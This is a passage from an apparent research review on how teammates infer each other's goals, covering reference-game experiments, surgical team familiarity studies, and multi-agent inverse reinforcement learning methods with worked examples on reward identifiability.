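| 2 | 84% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 100% |

If she has two-level beliefs and uses a short name only when she is at least 80% sure of it, she will describe the figure in full to her first two partners and start with the short name when talking to the third.

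The model also explains why descriptions get shorter. A speaker weighs how well a description will work against the effort of saying more words. Suppose each of two short descriptions has a 45% chance of suggesting the wrong figure. If she gives both, they both suggest the wrong figure only 20% of the time. About half the time they conflict, which leaves the listener unsure but not wrong. She therefore uses both at first to reduce the risk of misleading the listener, and can drop one once the listener has chosen correctly a few times.

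To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online in 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn through a chatbox, describing four tangrams over four rounds with each partner. The model's three main predictions held. Descriptions became about 17% shorter with each round, became about 54% longer when the partner changed, and started about 18% shorter with each new partner than with the one before. These percentages assume that the paper uses natural logarithms. People who weren't currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

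A speaker with separate beliefs about each partner would not begin with shorter descriptions as she met more people, and one who assumed that everyone shared a single language would not go back to longer descriptions with a new partner. But practice could account for some of the gradual shortening, since directors in the 1992 experiment used about a quarter fewer words for a newcomer than they had for their first partner, although the newcomer had shared nothing with them. Practice can't easily explain all of it, because Hupet and Chantraine found in 1992 that people who repeatedly described the same objects for an imaginary later reader didn't shorten their descriptions at all. The growing overlap in words is better evidence of a common vocabulary than length is, though a single shared language would predict it too.

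The same two-level structure could explain where people get their first guesses about a stranger's goals. If Luis had worked with five rescuers who all preferred searching, he could reasonably expect Dana to prefer it too. In the simulated kitchens of Wu, Wang and colleagues, such first guesses saved a pair of cooks more time than watching each other did. But Hawkins and colleagues tested only the meanings of words, and everyone in their experiment knew that the partner wanted to find the right figure.

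### What familiarity is worth

If patients do better when two doctors have often worked together, the doctors may have learned to cooperate, but they may also just be good doctors, or the hospital may send them easier cases. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, tried to separate these explanations using American Medicare records of two heart procedures, one that widens a blocked artery and one that bypasses it. Chen measured shared experience by counting how many times the doctor who performed the procedure had worked with the physicians who cared for the patient around the time of the procedure.

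An increase of one standard deviation in shared experience, which is a typical difference between teams, reduced deaths within 30 days by 0.6 percentage points for artery widening and 1.2 for bypasses. These are reductions of 10% and 14%. For every 1,000 bypass patients, it would mean about 12 fewer deaths. Chen dealt with the other explanations as follows:

- Easier patients: the main analysis covers people who arrived through the emergency department, when the hospital had usually set the physicians' rota weeks before. Among patients of the same surgeon, shared experience was unrelated to signs of how ill they were.
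- Better doctors: Chen compared patients of the same surgeon and adjusted for the physicians' own experience. A second analysis, which also removed lasting differences between physicians, gave reductions of 10% and 13%.
- Well-matched pairs who choose to work together: comparing teams with themselves over time gave similar results.
- More treatment: familiar teams used fewer medical resources, so they weren't simply doing more for each patient.

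This is strong evidence that familiarity itself helps. A surgeon's own experience only slightly reduced the benefit of shared experience. For artery widening, the surgeon's own experience would have to be about four standard deviations above average to cancel it.

*Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* (Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,374 operations of many kinds at one hospital. Operations were 1.9 to 3.7 minutes shorter when the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who works beside the surgeon in the sterile area, had one standard deviation more shared experience. Familiarity between the surgeon and the circulating nurse, who works outside that area, had a smaller effect that disappeared in one of the three main models. Familiarity between the two nurses had no significant effect. This suggests that people gain most from knowing the partners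 whose work is most closely tied to their own.

These results are less secure than Chen's. The comparisons control for lasting differences between staff, but not for the skill each person gains over the years. In addition, a nurse manager chose the teams with the details of each case in mind, so familiar pairs may have received harder or easier operations than other pairs.

Partners may get most of the benefit of familiarity quickly. In *Comment on “The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant”*, Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) discuss a study of 8,546 operations by Stelzl and colleagues, in which most of the drop in complications came in a pair's first 15 operations together. They point out that the study was observational, so it can't establish what caused the drop.

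Familiarity doesn't help every team. In *Team Composition and the Returns to Human Capital*, Kelly, Propper and Zaranko found that more patients died when hospital wards were short of experienced nurses, but found no clear benefit from nurses' experience with a particular team. In their 2020 meta-analysis, *Team tenure and team performance*, Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues found that members' individual tenure predicted performance better than their time together. Time together was linked to performance through members' motivation and feelings, so some of the value of familiarity may have little to do with knowing how a partner thinks.

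In the case of the heart patients, Chen suggests that a surgeon learns how a particular physician judges and reports a patient's condition, including what it means when that physician reports nothing. Physicians learn how a surgeon operates and adapt the aftercare. In the terms used for Dana and Luis, this is mostly knowledge of a partner's policy and abilities. The results also don't show that doctors learn each other's goals, since both the surgeon and the physician presumably want the patient to live.

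### Does common ground replace thinking about the partner?

Common ground seems to save people some work. Someone who has learned what a partner's silence means no longer has to wonder about it. A 1996 experiment by Brennan and Clark, described by Hawkins and colleagues, suggests that people use what they have settled without recalculating it. Speakers first called an object "the shoe", then switched to "the pennyloafer" when it appeared among other shoes. When it was later the only shoe again, many still said "the pennyloafer", although the shorter name would have worked.

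But a speaker can use common ground only if she knows whom she shares it with. The directors in 1992 kept track of this, and treated someone who had watched on video differently from someone who had sat beside them. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that partners also have to update their common ground from moment to moment, by checking that the other person is listening and has understood. So people still need a model of their partner, though much of it can be a memory of what the two have already settled.

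This memory can mislead when the partner's behavior changes. If Marcus becomes overworked and stops reporting minor problems, Elena will keep reading his silence as good news. She then has to ask why he is behaving this way, as she did in her first weeks. An analyst who sees only the settled period could similarly mistake a convention between the two for something one of them values.

### What a short experiment leaves out

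In the reference games, people build common ground within half an hour, but Elena and Marcus may work together for 20 years. Collins and colleagues argue that current models of how people understand each other, communicate and act together all leave out much of what happens over that much time.

Long-term partners often have goals for each other as well as for the task. A mentor may want a junior colleague to improve without being embarrassed about needing help, so she has to consider what he believes she thinks of him. She may also give him the job he does worst so that he can learn it. This would look like a mistake under Bayesian Delegation, where the only aim is to finish quickly. Collins and colleagues add that people may stay in a partnership because it feels fair or because they enjoy the work. They also note that partners invent new words for new ideas, whereas most models of communication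 are limited to a fixed list of phrases.

Collins and colleagues present no new data, and their criticism applies more to the models than to the idea of inferring goals from actions. A reward function can, in principle, include a colleague's progress or embarrassment, but each addition gives an observer another way to explain the same behaviour. They recommend using richer tasks, such as designing an object together on a computer, and asking partners whether the collaboration felt respectful and fair.

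Hospital records cover years of teamwork but don't show what the partners believed about each other. Laboratory experiments measure these beliefs but usually end within an hour or two. Researchers could track beliefs over a longer period by following new pairs for a year and asking each person every few weeks to predict what their partner would do in a situation they had never faced together. If people learn only habits, these predictions should hardly improve, even as the pair's everyday work gets faster. If they also learn what the partner cares about, they should come to predict the partner's actions more accurately than they predict a stranger's in the same job.

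## Recovering each teammate's reward function from a record of teamwork

An analyst who has only a recording of Dana and Luis's search can either build a program that copies what each of them did or estimate the reward functions that would have made their actions sensible.

### Why estimate rewards instead of copying behaviour

Copying a teammate's actions is simpler than recovering their reward function. In behaviour cloning, the most basic form of copying, a program learns which action a person took in each recorded situation and takes the same action when that situation comes up again. It needs no model of the building or of what happens when two people lift a stretcher.

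As with the wheeled stretcher, a reward function still predicts behavior in new situations that a copied policy doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues point out that policies alone also don't show why a team works badly. Suppose the recording shows Luis standing beside a victim for ten minutes while Dana opens doors. A policy for each of them could describe this perfectly without showing whether Dana cares less than Luis about carrying people out, or cares just as much but thought he didn't need help. A trainer would discuss priorities with her in the first case and hand out radios in the second.

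Copying also tends to fail in long tasks, because a small mistake takes the program into a situation that isn't in the record, where it hasn't learned what to do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, trained several programs on records of expert software agents making onion soup in a version of *Overcooked*. The experts scored 24.3 per game on average, and copying them (behaviour cloning) scored 0.01. The researchers' method, which estimates a reward function for each cook, scored 13.23.

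But estimating rewards wasn't enough by itself. A method that estimated each cook's rewards separately, without modelling the other cook, scored 0. The researchers' method could also train in the simulated kitchen, while behaviour cloning had only the record to learn from. And a good copy of people's behaviour may be enough to predict what they will do in the same task.

### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

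People who watch each other face much the same problem as the analyst, and *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) argues that they solve it in much the same way. Suppose you are waiting in a coffee shop for a scatterbrained friend. You first think she got distracted or lost track of time. Then you remember that the shop has a second branch next to her office, and realise she is probably there, wondering where you are.

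A reinforcement learning agent works out a policy from a model of the world and a reward function. Its actions change the world, and it updates its model. Jara-Ettinger matches these parts to the parts of theory of mind:

| Theory of mind | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Model of the world |
| Desires | Reward function |
| Intentions | Policy |
| Outcomes that change beliefs | State changes that update the model |

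You predict what your friend will do from what you think she believes and wants. To understand why she isn't there, you work backwards from her absence to her beliefs and desires. Inverse planning also works backwards from actions, so the experiments in which it matched people's judgements support Jara-Ettinger's comparison too. When the analyst estimates Dana's rewards, she uses a formal method to make the same kind of inference that Luis had to make on the spot.

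The comparison is loose in places. According to Jara-Ettinger, researchers don't agree on whether a reward function represents someone's goals, desires or intentions in a particular context. Human desires also have a structure that a list of values misses. Someone may enjoy coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither on its own. A reward function that adds a value for coffee to a value for sugar can't represent the second preference without a separate value for the combination. And if your friend goes for coffee partly for the company, knowing that she values the coffee shop highly isn't enough to predict where she would go in a strange town.

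Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. Many of the computer models assign a probability to every possible complete state of the world. But if you see Sally take a sip of coffee and spit it out, you conclude that she didn't know there was leftover wine in the cup, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that people assume others share most of their beliefs, and keep track only of the differences that matter.

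### Fitting one person's rewards

Wu and colleagues use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to turn a record into numbers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced this method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and used it to learn which roads taxi drivers prefer.

The method describes what happens in terms of features φ that the analyst chooses, such as "searches a room" or "carries out a victim". The reward is a weighted sum of them:

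reward = θ₁ × φ₁ + θ₂ × φ₂ + …, or θ·φ for short

The 0.63 that Wu and colleagues' Medic puts on evacuating a victim is one such weight. If the analyst adds up each feature over everything a person does, she gets the feature counts, for example "two rooms searched, one victim carried out". The total reward for a path is the weights multiplied by its feature counts, and the method assumes that

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · feature counts of the path)

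This is the softmax rule with β = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single actions, which can change the probabilities. Suppose three equally good corridors lead to a victim, and two of them begin behind the same door. If Dana applies the rule to the doors, rating each by the best route behind it, she takes the corridor with its own door 50% of the time and each of the others 25%. If she applies it to whole paths, she takes each corridor a third of the time. Ziebart and colleagues prefer the second result because, in the first, the probabilities of equally good routes depend on how the corridors branch.

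To find the weights, the analyst starts with a guess, calculates the feature counts it predicts, and corrects each weight by the error:

new weight = old weight + step size × (recorded count − predicted count)

Suppose Dana has four possible plans for each short shift: search two rooms, search one room and carry out one victim, carry out two victims, or rest. Over many shifts she averages 0.70 rooms and 1.20 victims. The analyst starts with both weights at 0, which makes the four plans equally likely, and uses a step size of 1.

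| | At the start | After one update | When the counts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on searching | 0 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Weight on carrying | 0 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Predicted rooms per shift | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Predicted victims per shift | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

The weight on searching falls at first because the starting guess predicts slightly too many searches. Once the weight on carrying rises, the model predicts too few searches, so the weight on searching rises too.

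With the final weights, Dana searches two rooms on 20% of shifts, does one of each job on 30%, carries two victims on 45% and rests on 5%. The counts would also match if she searched two rooms on 35% of shifts, carried two victims on 60% and rested on 5%. But then she would never mix the two jobs, and the counts give no evidence that she dislikes mixing them. "Maximum entropy" means choosing the probabilities that match the counts without adding preferences.

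A reward of this form depends only on the counts, so when the counts match, the simulated Dana gets as much reward as the real one, whatever the real weights are. This guarantee covers only behaviour, so the estimated weights can still be wrong.

### Why a team is harder

Luis may come over only if he thinks Dana will wait for him, whereas a door opens the same way whatever she wants. An analyst who fits Dana's rewards by treating Luis as part of the building would ignore this difference. Wu and colleagues mention an early traffic-routing method that treated teammates as part of the environment.

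Many other methods assume that the team's behaviour is an equilibrium. A central program guesses everyone's rewards, computes an equilibrium, compares it with the record and revises the guess. The result can be ambiguous because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as with one person, and because a team's reward functions can have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose the recording shows Dana and Luis both going to the victim in the east wing when there was another in the west wing. They may have valued the eastern victim more, or valued both equally and happened to settle on the east. In the second case, if the program tries equal values and computes the equilibrium in which both go west, it will reject the correct rewards.

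Villin and Dimitrakakis use a softer equilibrium, in which each person applies the softmax rule to what the others are likely to do. They state that this equilibrium is unique for any given rewards, but that is true only if people choose noisily enough. For example, if meeting in the same wing is worth 1 and β = 4, there are three equilibria: each person goes east 98% of the time, each goes west 98% of the time, or each chooses at random.

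The usual assumption that teammates knew each other's rewards can also bias the estimates. Suppose Luis wrongly concluded that Dana would never come, so he left the victim and went to search alone. An analyst who assumes he knew she wanted to help will probably conclude that he left because he didn't care much about the victim.

### Reconstructing what teammates believed

Wu and colleagues designed their method, MIRL-ToM, to avoid this mistake. It first reconstructs what each person could have believed about the other at each moment, then estimates rewards given those beliefs.

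In the first phase, the analyst writes a short list of reward profiles for each person and gives each profile a starting probability. She then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action in the record.

Suppose Luis has called for help, and Dana can go to him, search or wait. He considers three profiles for her and starts with no opinion about which is right. Then she goes to him.

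| Reward profile for Dana | Before | Chance that she goes to him | After she goes once | After she goes twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about searching | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Cares about helping teammates | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Has no goals and acts at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The updated probability of the helpful profile is 0.70 / (0.20 + 0.70 + 0.33), or 0.57. The probability of the random profile falls less than that of the searching profile because someone who acts at random will sometimes look helpful.

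These numbers describe what a person with this list could reasonably have concluded, not necessarily what Luis thought, because nobody asked him. The analyst can give Dana and Luis different lists and starting probabilities, or let each of them update only on what happened near them.

In the second phase, she estimates each person's rewards separately. For Luis, she does the following:

1. Guess the weights in his reward function.
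2. Work out his best policy under those weights, with a simulated Dana who behaves as he expected her to at that point in the record.
3. Run a number of simulated missions and add up his feature counts.
4. Compare these with his recorded counts, correct the weights, and repeat.

She then does the same for Dana, using a simulated Luis who behaves as Dana expected. The two calculations don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time, and neither requires a joint equilibrium.

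This lets the analyst explain a change in Luis's behaviour without assuming that his rewards changed. If he wandered off early in the search but stayed beside victims later, he may have cared about them equally throughout and only gradually learned that Dana would come.

### A test with simulated rescuers

Wu and colleagues tested MIRL-ToM on software agents, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it. They used the rescue task with the Medic and the Explorer. The agents didn't know where the victims were, planned two steps ahead and chose actions with a softmax rule. The Explorer couldn't prepare victims, wait or call for help. The researchers recorded 16 missions of 25 steps each.

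In the main test, the two agents knew each other's reward functions, but MIRL-ToM received only the recordings and a set of profiles. For each agent, the researchers wrote five:

- the true rewards;
- the opposite rewards, with the sign of every weight reversed;
- no goals, which produces random behaviour;
- only the parts of the true rewards that concern the agent's own job;
- only the social parts, such as responding to a call.

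They then compared four assumptions about what each agent believed. Under "truth known", each agent was always certain of the other's true rewards. Under "opposite", each was always certain that the other had the opposite rewards. Under "truth listed", each updated its beliefs over the true, opposite and random profiles. Under "truth missing", each updated its beliefs over the random, job-only and social-only profiles. An analyst of real people would at best be in the "truth missing" position.

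The first phase worked fairly well. When the true profile was on the list, it ended with a clearly higher probability than the random one, and the opposite profile ended with a very low probability. When the true profile was missing, the Medic's behaviour fitted the job-only profile best. The Explorer's behaviour fitted the job-only and social-only profiles about equally well, which is reasonable for an agent that both searches and answers calls.

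These are the weights that the second phase recovered:

| Feature | True weight | Truth known | Truth listed | Truth missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating a victim | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: preparing a victim | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: getting to a victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
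| Medic: calling for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Explorer: evacuating a victim | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: getting to a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The "opposite" assumption isn't in the table because the weights never settled. Evacuating a victim takes both agents, and an Explorer with the opposite rewards never evacuates anyone. The simulated Medic therefore couldn't complete the evacuations in the record, however large its reward for them, and the correction kept changing the weights. An analyst would notice this failure, but a profile that is only somewhat wrong might give stable weights that look plausible.

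Wu and colleagues argue that the recovered weights still show the relative importance of some features. This is partly true of the Medic, for whom dealing with victims remains important. But the Medic's true weight on evacuation is 21 times its weight on waiting, while the estimated weights are about equal. The researchers count waiting as part of dealing with victims because the Medic often has to wait for the Explorer. The Explorer's weights are even less stable, with evacuation ranking as its most important, second most important or least important feature depending on the assumption.

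The Medic's weights were about equally wrong when the method was given the Explorer's true rewards, so most of that error must come from the second phase, which only matches behaviour. A Medic with nothing better to do will probably wait whether waiting is worth 0.03 or 0.27, and will evacuate a victim whenever it can under either estimate.

The method did better at reproducing behaviour. The researchers simulated new missions with the recovered weights, compared the feature counts with the recorded ones, and added up the differences:

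| Rewards used in the simulation | Medic | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| Recovered, truth known | 4.52 | 3.06 |
| Recovered, truth listed | 7.53 | 2.13 |
| Recovered, truth missing | 4.50 | 1.26 |
| Opposite rewards | 30.55 | 14.84 |

Even the true rewards don't give a difference of zero, because the agents choose with some randomness. An agent with opposite rewards did none of the things the features count, so its difference equals the recorded total. The recovered rewards gave differences of 15% to 25% of that total for the Medic and 8% to 21% for the Explorer. Results were better when profiles were missing than when the list included the true one, but the researchers didn't test whether this was more than chance, and two of the Explorer's differences were smaller than the true rewards gave.

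Because totals can match even when individual choices don't, the researchers also compared the probabilities of each action at each step, using a measure that is 0 when they are identical. The recovered Explorer scored between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.32 for an explorer with opposite rewards. The recovered Medic scored between 0.10 and 0.13, about half the 0.25 for a medic with opposite rewards. So the recovered Medic did roughly the right amount of everything, but its action probabilities at individual steps were often wrong.

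### When the rescuers are strangers

In a second test, the agents had to learn each other's rewards during the mission, as Dana and Luis did. Each agent began by treating the true, opposite and random profiles as equally likely. The rewards that MIRL-ToM recovered gave differences of 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer, or about 7% and 15% of the recorded totals. The largest single error was in the Explorer's searches, with 6.5 per mission in the simulation instead of 8.25.

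Wu and colleagues designed the method for this situation, and it reproduced the behaviour well. But they don't report the recovered weights for this test, so it doesn't show whether the method learned what the agents wanted. They also didn't run a method that assumes known rewards on the same recordings, so we can't tell how much the reconstructed beliefs helped. Because the truth was among the agents' three hypotheses, they may have identified each other quickly and then behaved much like teammates who had known from the start.

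The profiles were also unusually good because the researchers built all of them from the true rewards, by reversing them, removing them or keeping only part of them. An analyst of a real team would have to invent profiles without knowing those rewards, and Luis's mistake about Dana shows how easily the right explanation can be missing. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating the rewards, adding the estimates to the list as new profiles, and repeating until the results stop changing. They haven't tested this, and they used no human data.

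### What later methods changed

Several later methods don't use the list of profiles. Haynam and colleagues' method assigns a value to each of an agent's actions, averaged over what its teammates are likely to do. For example, waiting beside a victim might be worth 3 to Luis if Dana comes and 0 if she doesn't. If she comes 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2.4 on average. Luis needs to know how often Dana comes but not why, just as Ruth could choose a door by counting how often Ben had used each one.

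Besides the kitchen, Haynam and colleagues tested the method in a game where two agents collect gems. An agent can pick up gems of its own colour alone for 1 point each. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but both agents must stand on purple gems at the same moment to collect them. The method earned 13.05 points per agent, compared with 14.42 for the experts. At a simulated crossroads with four cars, it scored 1.71, compared with 1.72 for the experts. All the experts were programs, and the researchers note that human biases may not fit the softmax rule. The method also assumes that each agent responds to how its teammates actually tend to act, which strangers don't yet know.

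Villin and Dimitrakakis changed what the reward function contains. They split it into what an agent wants for itself and how much it cares about everyone else:

reward = own reward + λ × average of the others' own rewards

Here λ is the agent's altruism, and works like a helper's ρ. Observing the same agent with different partners makes it possible to separate what the agent wants for itself from what it does for its partner. Suppose Ana keeps passing onions to Ben, who enjoys cooking. She may like passing onions, or she may want Ben to be happy. If she then works with Cara, who doesn't care about cooking, and stops passing onions, she was probably doing it for Ben.

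Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs, all of them selfish or slightly hostile. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, recordings of all three pairs gave errors of 0.008 for altruism and 0.016 for the chefs' own rewards. The same number of recordings from a single pair gave errors of 0.076 and 0.225. This is strong evidence that varying the partners helps, at least when the agents fit the model. But the model assumes that the chefs know each other's rewards, which the researchers justify by saying that the chefs are familiar with one another. They make this assumption because agents who were still learning would keep changing their behaviour, as strangers do.

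*Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sengadu Suresh, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extends reward inference to teams whose members can join or leave during a task. In a simulated firefighting task, the learned policies called in the second and third firefighters only when they were useful. This took about two steps longer than having all three present throughout, but scored higher (37.9 compared with 35.7) because each extra firefighter carried a penalty. The method estimates one reward function for the whole team, so it can't show that two members want different things.

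*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses symmetries in a task. In a test where a swarm of agents had to meet, the method recovered rewards that favoured sensible moves, while the same method without symmetry recovered rewards that favoured moves away from the meeting. The comparison covers one agent at one randomly chosen moment, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

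*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) first tests whether the agents are coordinating at all, a step most of these methods skip. The test is whether their behaviour could be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. The method reconstructs what each member values only if the record passes. Dana and Luis's search might fail this test, since two people who misunderstand each other can easily do something that suits neither.

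Copying has improved as well. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, Seo and Unhelkar (2025) model each teammate as picking a sub-task and then acting on it, somewhat like the cooks who used Bayesian Delegation. The sub-tasks are hidden, and each teammate may see only part of the scene. When the researchers labelled the sub-tasks in 20% of the recordings, their program identified the agents' current sub-tasks correctly 57% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% to 50% for guessing. In a box-moving task, it scored as well as the experts, while behaviour cloning scored lowest, so behaviour cloning's poor results don't show that all copying fails. But the program needs a list of the possible sub-tasks, and identifying a teammate's current sub-task doesn't show how much they care about it.

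### Working from recordings alone

Many of these methods, including MIRL-ToM, need a simulator in which the program can try out its current guess, but an analyst of a real team may have only recordings. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works from recordings alone. It learns from what followed each action in the recordings how that action tends to affect the features later on, and it finds weights that make the recorded actions look better than alternatives.

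In a version of the gem game, agents trained with this method averaged 2.95 points, compared with 2.59 for Haynam and colleagues' method and 3.58 for the experts. The method also works when agents can move any distance in any direction, rather than only in a few fixed steps. In that harder setting, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.83, in a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, to 0.34, for an agent that had to keep another away from a target. Zhang and colleagues claim only to find rewards that are compatible with the behaviour, not the one true reward function.

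Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to real mice, working in pairs that got a reward only if both animals went to the same place. Over time, one mouse in each pair came to lead while the other followed. The leaders' estimated rewards depended mostly on their own location. The followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner, and significantly more than the leaders' did (p = 0.026), although there were only five pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that followers are motivated to stay near the leader. But followers may want only the reward and stay close because they expect their partner to find the right place. The reward function included only the animals' positions and the distance between them, so it couldn't distinguish this from valuing closeness for its own sake.

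To tell them apart, an analyst would have to know what the follower expected of the leader. Zhang and colleagues' method includes beliefs about others, and can in principle represent either equilibrium or a fixed number of reasoning levels. In practice, it derives these beliefs from the recordings by assuming that each animal predicts its partner as accurately as the full set allows. This assumption may suit mice that have trained together for a long time, but a stranger in the first minutes of a search has seen almost none of the recorded behaviour. Zhang and colleagues leave joint inference of each individual's beliefs and rewards to future work.

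## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal about rewards

MIRL-ToM reproduced much of the simulated Medic's behaviour even though the reward weights it inferred were badly wrong. More recordings might not have helped, because different reward functions can lead to the same choices.

### Strong preferences and careful choices

Suppose an analyst has hundreds of recordings in which Dana could either help a victim or search another room, and she helped 88% of the time. Under the softmax rule, this percentage depends only on β multiplied by the gap between the two values:

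log(P(help) / P(search)) = β × (value of helping − value of searching)

Here the left side comes to about 2, so any β and gap that multiply to 2 fit the recordings equally well. The table shows two such pairs for Dana. In the last column, helping takes two minutes longer than before, and each minute lowers her reward by 1.

| Account of Dana | Extra value of helping | β | Chance she helps | Chance she helps if it takes longer |
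|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants to help, chooses noisily | 4 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| Slightly prefers helping, chooses carefully | 1 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The analyst can't tell the two accounts apart from the original recordings, but she could with recordings in which helping took longer. Those would let her work out whether helping is worth four minutes to Dana or only one. She still couldn't tell how much Dana minds losing a minute, because doubling every reward and halving β would leave all the predictions the same.

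Adding the same amount to every reward also changes nothing, as long as Dana's choices don't affect how long the mission lasts. If the analyst assumes that Dana always takes a best action, a reward of zero for everything explains any recording, because all actions are then equally good.

The analyst could even set β to −2 and conclude that Dana slightly prefers searching but usually picks the worse option. Most people would dismiss this, but the choices alone don't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is general. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts their study of programs that learn a person's rewards and way of choosing together, from the same behaviour, favouring the simplest combined explanation. Such programs can always arrive at useless explanations that fit the behaviour.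 The analyst therefore has to assume something about how people choose, as observers do when they judge a person's detours by how that person usually moves.

### Two reasons to open the left door

Some reward functions agree about everything Dana does in one building and disagree about the next. Suppose she stands in a lobby with two doors, and there is a victim behind the left one. With γ = 0.9, both of these reward functions fit what she does:

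| Action | Reward if she values the rescue | Reward if she values the door |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the left door | 0 | 9 |
| Opening the right door | 0 | 0 |
| Treating the victim | 10 | 0 |
| Leaving the building without treating the victim | 0 | −10 |

Whether Dana values the rescue or the left door, going left from the lobby is worth 9 more than going right, because a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now. Beside the victim, treating is worth 10 more than leaving in both cases. But if the next victim is behind the right door, a Dana who values the rescue will go right, and one who values the left door will go left.

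The second column comes from the first by a method that computer scientists call potential shaping. It gives each situation a bonus, which can be any number, and then sets

new reward = old reward + γ × bonus of the next situation − bonus of the present one

Here the bonus is 10 for being beside the victim and 0 everywhere else. Dana gains the bonus when she moves beside the victim and loses it when she leaves, so her best course of action stays the same.

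Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. In both fields, choices alone provide too little information to determine the rewards. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities. Economists often deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every situation, for example by assuming that doing nothing is worth 0. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards can still fit the behaviour perfectly but give wrong predictions when circumstances change. In an extreme case, the analyst could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often Dana takes it, which always fits when β = 1 but only restates her policy.

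This weakens the main argument for estimating rewards instead of copying behaviour. If the analyst picks the wrong reward function from the many that fit, the estimated rewards may predict behaviour in a new situation no better than a copied policy would. However, Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. For example, both accounts of Dana make the same prediction about what she would do if she started the mission beside the victim.

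### Watching the same person in two places

Observing Dana in a second building, with the victim behind the right door, would settle the question about her. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, observing someone in two environments is enough to identify their rewards, up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Repainting the doors would not help, because the left door would still lead to the victim.

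The result depends on the person's rewards staying the same and on the analyst having the right model of how the person chooses. If both hold, analysts of teamwork have a practical reason to record people in varied tasks, even if that means fewer recordings of each task. A new partner can also serve as a new environment, because calling for help has a different result if nobody comes. That is probably part of why Villin and Dimitrakakis got much better estimates from simulated chefs who had worked with several partners. But when a real person changes partners, her beliefs about the partner also change, and the analyst has to separate the effects of those beliefs from those of her rewards.

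### Wrong assumptions end up in the rewards

Suppose Dana often has to choose between a quick job worth 1 to her now and a rescue three steps away worth 2. She is impatient, with γ = 0.7, so the rescue is worth only 0.69 to her when she chooses. With β = 1, she does the quick job 58% of the time. An analyst knows that the quick job is worth 1 but assumes that γ is 0.9. To explain the same 58%, the analyst has to conclude that the rescue is worth 0.94 to Dana, slightly less than the quick job. The analyst's model fits the recordings exactly, but she has mistaken Dana's impatience for less concern for victims. If a victim then turned up right beside Dana, the model would predict a 49% chance that she chooses the rescue, but the true chance is 73%.

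Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes of this kind are harmless. They counted a mistake as harmless if an analyst with unlimited recordings would still infer the right reward function for practical purposes, which they defined by two standards. The looser one requires the estimated rewards to make the same policies best as the true rewards do. The stricter one requires the estimated rewards to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true rewards do.

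- If the analyst assumes that people always take a best action, she can't afford any mistake about how they choose.
- If she assumes the softmax rule, she can have the wrong β and still meet the stricter standard. To meet the looser one, she needs only that the person gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often.
- If she uses maximum causal entropy, a close relative of the method that Wu and colleagues used, she can be wrong about how much randomness there is and still meet the stricter standard, but she can't be wrong about anything else.

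Under all three assumptions, an analyst fails both standards if she has the wrong discount factor γ or is wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, because researchers often choose γ more or less arbitrarily. They also found that none of the three assumptions guarantees that the analyst will identify the best policy in a new environment, even if she has made no mistakes.

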